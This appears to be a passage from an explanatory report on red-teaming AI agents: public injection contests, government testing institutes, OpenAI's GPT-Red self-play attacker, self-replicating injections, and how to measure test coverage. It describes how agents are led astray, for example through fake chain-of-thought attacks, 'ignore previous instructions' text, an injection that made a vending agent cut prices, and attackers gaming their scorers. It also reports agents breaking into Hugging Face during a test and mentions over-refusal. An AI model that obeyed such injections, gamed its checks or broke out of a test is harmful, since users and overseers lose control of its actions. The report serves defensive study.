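On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its public testing platform, the Arena, with its largest contest so far. Kahn reports that the contest offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections against AI agents, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, whose models face these attacks, sponsored the prizes.

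Contestants attack models in simulated environments, with the models' normal safeguards in place, and a person must direct each agent. In June 2025, before the relaunch, the Arena's rules also required contestants to write every attack by hand, without scripts or automated tools, and barred them from sharing jailbreaks until Gray Swan had awarded all the prizes. These rules rewarded human ingenuity and made copying harder. But real attackers use scripts, so a model that does well under such rules might do worse against a program that tries 10,000 variations overnight.

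Some organisers also hide whose model is under attack. The terms of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* from GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, disqualify anyone who tries to identify the model's owner. This stops contestants from singling out a company they dislike, but it also protects the owner from embarrassment.

Prizes influence what contestants look for. In its 2025 contest on agents, Gray Swan set aside $10,000 for "over-refusals", in which an agent refuses a harmless request, with $500 for each of the 20 people who found the most. Without that money, contestants would have had little reason to report them. Gray Swan set aside another $5,000 for newcomers, with $100 for each of the first 50 to succeed. The ten people with the most successful attacks could also have fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.

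Most contestants will not make a living this way. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a 23-year-old security engineer who entered more than 1,000 of the Arena's challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He started because he found it funny to watch models fail. Sponsors pay nothing for failed attempts, so they get a great deal of work for their prize money, but they depend on people who enjoy the work or hope it will lead to a job.

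Gray Swan also runs private contests for leading developers, sometimes using models without safeguards. It vets the participants, who sign confidentiality agreements. These contests can examine abilities too dangerous to offer to the public, but outsiders may never learn what the testers found. Gray Swan finds some of these testers through its public Arena, where it can invite the best performers to work on paid engagements.

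Gray Swan has several interests in the results. According to Forbes, its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan also uses contestants' attacks to train Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter for AI products. These interests don't mean the results are wrong, but readers should know about them before treating the results as a neutral assessment of these companies' models.

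In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public record of safety tests and said that, unlike its private work for developers, it pays for these tests itself and keeps full editorial control. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA but still published an unflattering result for the company, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November contest, at 11.4% of attempts. However, developers still help pay for the evidence, because Gray Swan collects attacks for its tests from the public contests, and developers have sponsored at least some of the prizes.

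Another difficulty is how much to reveal about the attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) released the data from a Microsoft contest on prompt injection, so other researchers can examine the attacks. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private because developers might otherwise train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and a model could then pass by recognising the test. Secrecy reduces that risk, but everyone else has to trust Gray Swan's choice of questions.

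### The British and American government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science department, tests advanced models before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on developers to share them voluntarily.

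That goodwill looked uncertain in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited a report in The Telegraph that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. An institute that tests foreign companies' models may therefore need permission from their government as well as from the companies.

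OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, and the institute published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after the release. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the model broke through the simulated network of a fictional research company in just over five hours, without human help. AISI had spent five months building and securing the test. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that the attack used about $50 of computing and that the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

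The test measured the model's capability without its usual safeguards. OpenAI said it released the model with stricter protections. A separate red-team exercise would be needed to find out whether a criminal could get past them. The simulated company also had no human defenders, who might have noticed the intrusion. However, AISI thinks the model can probably do more than it showed in the test.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) presents itself more as a partner than a regulator. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it doesn't want to impose requirements on developers, and will work with them on good practice that could later become formal standards. This probably helps it get access. It also means a developer can listen to the institute's concerns and release the model anyway.

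The American counterpart, long known as CAISI and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in a weaker position. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

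Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the technology industry, while others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money and influence. The account relies on anonymous sources and gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders can't check whether findings were altered if the centre publishes nothing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had also not released the government's voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which they had finalised in August.

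Both institutes have also taken part in public contests. The US institute joined AISI as a judge of Gray Swan's 2025 contest on agents (Gray Swan, 2025). Gray Swan designed its later contest on indirect prompt injection with both institutes and with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). Staff from all five then helped write that paper. This involvement gave the institutes influence over a large test of commercial models, but it also means they can't serve as an outside check on that study.

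### When a testing firm changes hands

A tester's independence can also change after a customer hires it. OpenAI has moved to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, and CrowdStrike has moved to buy Dreadnode, which specialises in attacks on AI systems.

The two deals raise different problems. If Promptfoo's staff test an OpenAI model as OpenAI employees, they are an internal red team. A rival developer might also hesitate to show them an unreleased product. CrowdStrike doesn't compete with OpenAI to build the leading models, so Dreadnode could still test those models from outside. But CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasise dangers that its own products address.

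The new owners may also improve the testing. A small firm inside OpenAI could see training data and source code that OpenAI would never send to a contractor, and its findings could reach engineers the same day. People outside the company lose more, because they have fewer independent firms to turn to for a second opinion. A customer hiring a tester should first ask who owns it, which developers pay it and whether it can publish findings they dislike.

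### What companies have to do, and what they have promised

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and document it, but they may use their own staff. Developers that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also commit to using independent evaluators, with some exceptions. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025) requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but a developer could comply by saying that it used none.

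In the United States, the broadest promise to use outsiders is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. In early December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance with the accord by 31 January 2027.

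An auditor would check whether the email assistant's maker follows its own rules, for example by asking for proof that it repaired every serious flaw before the release. A red team would instead send the assistant a forged invoice and see whether it paid. The company could pass the audit by following weak rules perfectly, or fail because of missing records even though nobody could trick the assistant. An auditor might order new attacks to check the company's claims, but hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee this.

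OpenAI has gone further than hiring an auditor. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which OpenAI links to the accord. Depending on the task, the four firms may see source code, training data and unfinished models, and talk to the engineers, which is much more access than an invited expert normally gets.

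The outside testers' tasks combine testing with review. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is closer to an audit. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

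OpenAI made these agreements under pressure after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and announced them around the time California sued it over that attack and other incidents. It also chose the four organisations itself. Their deeper access should still let them find problems that no contestant could see from a chat window, and published reports would let outsiders judge whether OpenAI had acted on the findings.

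## How much of the work can be automated?

In automated red teaming, software generates, runs and scores the attacks. It can try thousands overnight, while a person writing them by hand might try a hundred in a day, and it can repeat them all after the product's next update. This appeals to companies that change their products often. But someone still has to tell the software what to attack, what counts as harm and how to recognise it.

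### The basic loop

Suppose the maker of the email assistant wants to know whether an incoming email could make the assistant forward a contract to a stranger. A person sets that goal and decides that the attacker may write only the body of one email. A language model acting as the attacker writes the email. The program delivers it to a test copy of the assistant and asks for a summary of the day's mail. A scorer checks whether the contract went out. If it didn't, the attacker model receives a record of what the assistant did, revises the email and tries again, until it succeeds or uses up its budget.

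The scorer can be ordinary code or, when success is a matter of judgement, another language model.

An automated attacker succeeds much more often when it can revise its attack. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, compared two ways of using the same attacker model at OpenAI. In one, it made every attempt independently. In the other, it saw the result of each attempt before making the next. More attempts led to more success both ways, but seeing the results helped for any given number of attempts, especially a large one. In another test, an attacker extracted a secret PIN from a model by asking questions that gradually narrowed down the possibilities.

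### From generated questions to trained attackers

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, built an early version of the loop at DeepMind. One language model wrote questions for a chatbot, the chatbot answered, and a classifier picked out tens of thousands of offensive answers. Some of the attacking models simply wrote large numbers of questions, while others were trained by reinforcement learning to write questions that drew offensive replies.

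But rewarding an automated attacker for success encourages it to repeat whatever worked. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often reused known strategies or produced a range of new ones that failed. Researchers at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, tried to solve this by also rewarding the attacker for "curiosity", meaning for trying prompts unlike its earlier ones. Their method covered a much wider range of inputs than other automated methods, and it drew toxic replies from a chatbot to which human experts had added safeguards.

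Microsoft built a more practical tool, PyRIT, and released it as open-source software in 2024. A tester assembles the loop by choosing the product to attack, a set of prompts, ways to alter them (such as translation or encoding) and a scorer. The tester can also have a language model continue a conversation and change its approach after each reply. In one exercise on a Copilot product, Microsoft's red team generated several thousand hostile prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft presented PyRIT as an aid to its testers, who still chose the type of harm.

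By late 2025, OpenAI was training automated attackers for a harder target, the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type for a user. According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning and let it test each idea in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. In one resulting attack, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent opened a hostile email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

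Earlier automated attackers had mostly made a model produce a certain phrase or take one wrong action. OpenAI's attacker could lead a browser agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and it used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks and used records of them to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. The attacker could see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show outsiders, so the results are good evidence that the flaws existed but not of how soon an outsider would have found them.

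### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI went much further with GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and the models defending against it train at the same time.

In a typical round, a defender works on an ordinary task, such as answering a question from web pages. The program pauses the defender just before it reads one of the pages. GPT-Red receives the user's latest message, the original page and a harmful goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. It can try several versions of the page on the defender before submitting one. Other software then checks that the attack follows the rules, which normally let GPT-Red change only one tool's response or a few unprotected files. An attack that breaks the rules earns no reward. If the attack passes the check, the defender resumes its task with the hostile page in place.

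GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and completes the user's task. If it didn't have to complete the task, it could do well by refusing to read anything. Training then adjusts both models, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

Early in training, GPT-Red's attacks simply told the defender to ignore previous instructions. Later attacks imitated the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning. A defender that read such text on a web page could mistake the attacker's instructions for its own earlier conclusions. Wallace and colleagues call this a "fake chain-of-thought" attack. GPT-Red found it independently of another research group, which discovered it at about the same time.

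In preliminary experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. Attacks that an early version of the attacker found against one of nine models often failed against the other eight, which suggests that it had learned to adapt to its target.

OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, using about as much computing power as a recent GPT-5 model's reinforcement learning. Few other organisations could afford this. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it, which means outsiders can't easily check its results.

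### Success in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for people

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated the indirect prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues had run. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

This is strong evidence that GPT-Red can write effective attacks for situations it has not seen before. The size of its lead is harder to interpret, because the 13% figure for humans may reflect a typical attack more than the best that hundreds of people could do together. Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison as one of average attack success rates. The 13% is probably not the share of scenarios in which at least one contestant succeeded, since people in the original contest beat even the most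 resistant model in 35% of the scenarios and are unlikely to have managed only 13% against GPT-5.1.

Part of GPT-Red's lead over people came from being able to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without practising. It did substantially better once it could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped.

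People had also done much of the work before GPT-Red started. They had invented the scenarios, chosen the harmful actions and decided where the hostile text could go, so the contest tested only how well GPT-Red could write an attack within those limits. Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is generally better than people, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss.

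OpenAI's copy tested the model without the other defences a product would have, so the 84% rate does not mean that a criminal would succeed against 84% of real products. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the rates from OpenAI's tests are not the probability of a real breach, and that independent tests are still needed.

### The vending machine

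OpenAI tried GPT-Red on one working product, Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise in. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to make Vendy order something worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

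GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine. It added false details to its message to make it seem to come from a trusted administrator. This shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live agent, which many automated tests never establish. But Vendy was only one product, and the simulation closely matched it. Someone attacking a bank's agent would have to build a simulation without knowing how the bank had set up the agent.

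A separate test better shows what the training added. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 model each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then got stuck while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

### Using the attacks to train GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models harder to attack. Earlier versions supplied attacks for training previous GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.6, the researchers measured how often each attack in a set succeeded, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left some kinds of task out of training entirely, including coding with an agent.

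GPT-5.6 did better than OpenAI's earlier models on all the tests of indirect prompt injection, but the results varied widely.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the copy of the contest | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people had written for the original contest | None succeeded |
| Strongest attacks, and kinds of task withheld from training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |

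The last row is the hardest test because the researchers kept the most successful attacks for it. Scoring errors may also have lowered the results. The third row is less impressive than it looks because those attacks were fixed, while a person attacking GPT-5.6 directly could revise them. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives the rate in the second row as about 3.8%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 such emails could expect about 38 to work if no other defence stopped them.

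GPT-Red also supplied many of the attacks used in both training and testing. A model could therefore become very good at resisting GPT-Red's style of attack but remain weaker against attackers who take a different approach. The human attacks are a partial check on this, but new attacks by outsiders would be a better one.

OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests more often. This matters because an email assistant that ignored every instruction in an email would resist hidden commands but could not tell its user that the boss wants a report by Friday.

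### Injections that copy themselves

In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6 against automated attackers, OpenAI found prompt injections that could make an agent copy them into its own output. It disclosed them on 25 September. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes an example in which an instruction hidden in an email made an agent quote the whole email in its reply. The reply carried the instruction to the recipient, whose own agent might read it and do the same. OpenAI compared this to a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine.

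Other examples involved files and Slack messages. In one, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools, and its published examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents passing it on. OpenAI described the attack as new, but an earlier research demonstration, Morris II, had used self-replicating prompts against email assistants.

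The discovery was only partly automated. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI had given the attacker the additional goal of making the target repeat the injection somewhere public. So people had thought of the danger, and the software found ways to bring it about. An attacker in the style of GPT-Red found the email and file attacks, while an ordinary GPT-5.5 model found the Slack attack. OpenAI now includes self-replication among GPT-Red's goals when it trains new models.

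### Attacks that GPT-Red covers less well

GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks that develop over several messages, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Wallace and colleagues plan to expand its training on all three, and don't claim that only people can carry out such attacks. For now, a company with a tool like GPT-Red would have good reason to keep human testers on these problems, including long conversations with distressed users.

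The training rules exclude other kinds of flaws. GPT-Red mostly changes something that a model reads, so it would not test for the outdated video program that Microsoft's red team exploited, or for ordinary code that ignores a confidential label. A company could build other automated tools to find those flaws, but a good score against GPT-Red would not show whether an application has them.

### Using AI to attack ordinary networks

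GPT-Red is an AI that attacks other AI systems. A red team can also use AI to attack an ordinary company network by targeting its passwords, servers and badly configured accounts. People sometimes call both "AI red teaming", but an agent that is good at stealing passwords may be useless for testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

Fabian proposes that red teams build an agent for network attacks one part at a time. Suppose the furniture shop's red team carries out four exercises a year. In the first, it automates reconnaissance, or mapping the shop's network and finding likely ways in. In the next, it builds a subagent that tries to get into one machine, and in a later one, a subagent that moves from that machine to others. A program called an orchestrator passes each subagent's results to the next. After a handful of exercises, the team could simulate a complete attack.

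Fabian's main aim is to prepare the blue team for criminals who use agents. An agent may finish its attack before a person has read the first alarm. If the shop's security staff take ten minutes to approve blocking an account, and the agent needs only four to copy the customer database, the approval comes too late to stop it. The exercise would also show whether the staff can tell a hostile agent from those employees use for legitimate work.

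Building in stages lets the team check each part before relying on it, but connecting the parts could be difficult. If four subagents each succeed 80% of the time, and each depends on the one before, the whole attack succeeds about 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>). Fabian presents a plan but reports no results. A team that followed the plan would need strict limits on which systems the agent could reach, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

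### The work that remains with people

People still have to decide which failures matter. The clinics' red team could ask an attacker model to make the chatbot swear, reveal another patient's illness or recommend a fatal dose, and the software would pursue each goal with equal effort. A language model can suggest more goals, as GPT-4 Turbo did in OpenAI's 2024 research, but someone who knows the clinics has to judge which failures could kill a patient and which would only embarrass management.

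Expert judgement is also difficult to automate. Bullwinkel and colleagues think language models can often recognise hate speech but are less reliable judges of answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. Language and culture cause similar problems. The Financial Times (2023) reported that one of the outside experts who tested GPT-4 found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, said that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me". A program could count invented names in Farsi once somebody knew to look for them, but a scoring rule for the tone Gollo noticed would be much harder to write.

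Automated attackers can find new ways to reach a goal, as OpenAI's did with Atlas. Noticing a new kind of failure is harder to automate, because no goal or scorer exists for it yet. When GPT-4o imitated a user's voice, testers recognised the problem because they knew how a conversation should sound. A scorer that checked the words for forbidden content would have missed it. A language model reviewing the recordings might have detected it, but only if it received the sound as well as the words and was told to report anything odd.

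Finally, someone has to check the scorer, because an attacker rewarded for high scores will also learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model was told never to use Unicode symbols, a rule meant to prevent emojis and pictograms. The attacker got the model to reply in Chinese. The scoring program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols and recorded a success, although nothing harmful had happened. Wallace and colleagues found that such tricks were common. Human inspection also showed that the only apparent success among the old contest attacks on GPT-5.6 was a scoring error.

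Even a small scoring error rate matters when few attacks succeed. Suppose a program makes 10,000 attacks on the email assistant, 50 succeed, and the scorer wrongly counts 1% of the failed attacks as successes. It will report about 150 successes, two-thirds of them false. Such inaccuracy was one reason the practitioners in Ren and colleagues' study distrusted automated tools. A tester can read all 150 reports in a day or two. She should also read a random sample of the attacks the scorer marked as failures, since it may be missing a type of harm its designers never thought of.

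## How does a team know whether it has tested enough?

A red team could attack the email assistant for a month, by hand and with software, without finding anything serious. A successful attack would prove that a failure exists, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the assistant is safe. The assistant may have no serious flaws, or the team may have stopped too early or never tried the right kind of attack. The team can use simple arithmetic to work out how many attempts it takes to find a rare failure, but this helps much less with an attack that nobody has thought of.

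### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time someone tries it. It then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *p* is 0.05%, the rate at which GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after 100 attempts, 39% after 1,000 and 99% after 10,000. A tester who wrote 100 attacks by hand would probably see them all fail, even though a criminal whose software made 10,000 attempts would almost certainly get through.

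Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who sees why one email failed can improve the next, which raises his chances, while a mail provider that blocks him after 50 emails lowers them. Repeating an identical prompt may also be pointless, because developers can set a model to always choose its most likely words, which makes its replies much the same.

An average can also hide large differences between attacks. Suppose testers send the same 100 hostile emails to two assistants, and each obeys 10% of them. Assistant A always obeys only the same ten emails, while Assistant B has a 10% chance of obeying any given email. If the testers send each email 20 times, Assistant A still fails on only ten of them, but Assistant B will probably fail at least once on about 88. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw a related effect with 100 harmful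 requests. Making a model's replies more random hardly changed the average success rate of a single attempt, except at the highest settings, but it greatly changed how the success rates of individual requests were spread around that average.

A team can also use the same formula when every attack fails. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 random and independent trials would all fail only about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). A team that sees no successes in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To lower the limit to 0.05%, the team would need about 6,000 trials without a success.

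A limit of 1% would still allow up to 1,000 failures a month if the furniture shop's assistant handles 100,000 conversations. The limit also applies only to cases like those the team tried. If the shop picked its 300 trials at random from past customers' messages, it would learn about ordinary customers, but not about a fraudster who hides instructions in a photograph. Red teams usually choose the attacks they think most likely to work, so their success rates aren't estimates of how often real attacks will succeed.

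### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose a team compares two versions of the email assistant by making 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios.

| Illustrative result | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful attempts | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Most serious result | A newsletter marked as read | A contract sent to a stranger |

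The new version is five times better if the team counts attempts, but ten times worse if it counts scenarios. The rate per attempt matters more when an attacker gets only one or two tries, and the rate per scenario matters more when the attacker can keep trying. The two rates can differ widely, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described. OpenAI calculates GPT-Red's 0.05% as an average over attempts, so comparing it with the share of scenarios in which an earlier model failed would be misleading.

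Neither rate measures severity. All 50 successes against the old version had trivial effects, while one of the ten against the new version gave away a contract. A team that reported only the fall from 5% to 1% would make a dangerous release look like an improvement.

Comparing rates from different tests is even riskier. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that no doctor would prefer a new treatment because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. They argue that researchers often make this kind of mistake with attack success rates, for example by comparing one attack's result on a single try with another's best result from many. An attack that works 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 50 independent tries about 92% of the time, so a reader who overlooks the number of tries could mistake the same attack for two very different ones.

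Two tests can be compared fairly only if they use the same harmful goals, the same conditions for the attacker and the same definition of success. The judge, whether a person or a program, also has to apply that definition accurately, and the definition has to be sensible. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a program could detect perfectly whether a reply contains the word "hibiscus" and still be useless as a test of safety. Making more attempts would make the results more precise, but it wouldn't correct any of these problems.

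Coverage, the share of possible failures the team has tested for, is the hardest thing to measure. Nobody can list every possible attack, so the team can measure coverage only against its own list. For the email assistant, it might list five places where text can enter, six kinds of actor and four kinds of harm, which gives 120 combinations. If it has tested 90 of them, it has covered 75% of the list and can see which 30 to try next. But a team that didn't know an approved Microsoft service could fetch outside addresses would not have put EchoLeak's route on its list.

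### When more attacks produced a weaker defence

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of coverage. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this by training agents to resist attacks that automated tools had found.

Researchers ran two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Both tools practised on the same 560 pairs of tasks, each made up of a task the user wanted done and a harmful task from a hidden instruction. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack not used in the training.

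The copy trained on more attacks was easier to hijack. It carried out the hidden instruction in 47.5% of test tasks under the most effective of the three attacks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

The researchers repeated the experiment with another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model learns to copy its own correct behaviour from tasks without an attack. They also built a third attack tool, PIPETTE-Red. The table shows each trained agent's highest hijacking rate.

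| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

The probable explanation is that RL-Hammer and PISmith, like earlier automated attackers, kept repeating a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but they mainly responded to differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper had already reported that the tool could satisfy these features by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

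To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to a set of basic strategies. Another language model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies explained attacks from a separate source. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE-Red, which earned an extra reward when a successful attack used a strategy it hadn't found before, reached about 0.6. It also collected the most attacks, 8,299, and produced the strongest defence in all four cases, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied.

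This evidence is weaker than the headline figures make it look. The final test had only 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. Two of the three attacks could also make about 250 attempts at each task. The rates therefore show how often intensive attacks succeed against known weak points, and an ordinary attack would succeed much less often. The gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is eight tasks. In the other three comparisons between PISmith and RL-Hammer, the gap is only one or two tasks, and one of those comparisons favours PISmith. He and colleagues haven't checked the grading model against human judgement, and they accept that repetition may not be the only cause.

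Even so, anyone who buys an AI product can use the result. When a vendor says it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) suggests asking how many of them were the same attack. A red team can ask this about its own findings. If 480 of its 500 successful emails claim that the summary is already finished, those 480 emails all exploit the same weakness.

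A team that no longer finds anything new should also be careful about stopping for that reason. RL-Hammer's collection levelled off even though PIPETTE-Red could still find new strategies against the same model. A human team can get stuck in the same way, and a few days with new testers or a different tool would help show whether it has.

Training against attacks can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed about 40% of them before training, but only about 15% after learning by copying from RL-Hammer's collection. An agent that abandons most of its work is hard to hijack, so the team should report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

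### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a new defence against a fixed set of known attacks. The results can look excellent, partly because they designed the defence with similar attacks in mind. But once the defence is in place, real attackers can see what it blocks and change their approach.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. One of the 12 was Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that a model will not obey it. Against Spotlighting and a similar defence, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive ones more than 95%. More than 500 people also took part in a contest, and together they succeeded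 in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

These results don't mean that a casual attacker could defeat most defences, because Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with a great deal of computing power. They were testing whether each defence could fail, not how many resources that would take. They also tested each defence separately, whereas a product can combine several and limit what its agent is allowed to do. Still, a good score against old attacks is poor evidence that a defence will stop new ones. When a red team tests a repaired product, it should tell some of its testers exactly how the repair works and give them time to look for a way around it.

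### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming can come close to security theatre, a display of precautions that makes people feel safer without protecting them much. They base this on public accounts of six exercises and a survey of 104 research papers.

Many of the exercises had broad goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, so it was hard to say afterwards whether they had succeeded. Only three of the six accounts included specific examples of the failures, and none gave the full cost. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The accounts often described the repairs too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether they had worked. Feffer and colleagues fear that red teaming could turn into "approval-stamping", in which a company reassures people by saying it held an exercise, without explaining what it found or fixed.

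None of the exercises led to a decision against release. The developers may have fixed the worst problems first, but pressure from managers could also explain this, so it doesn't prove that the exercises were theatre. The six cases are also a small, early sample, and companies may do careful work that they never publish. In every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues want to keep it, but with clearer goals, better reports and other kinds of evaluation alongside.

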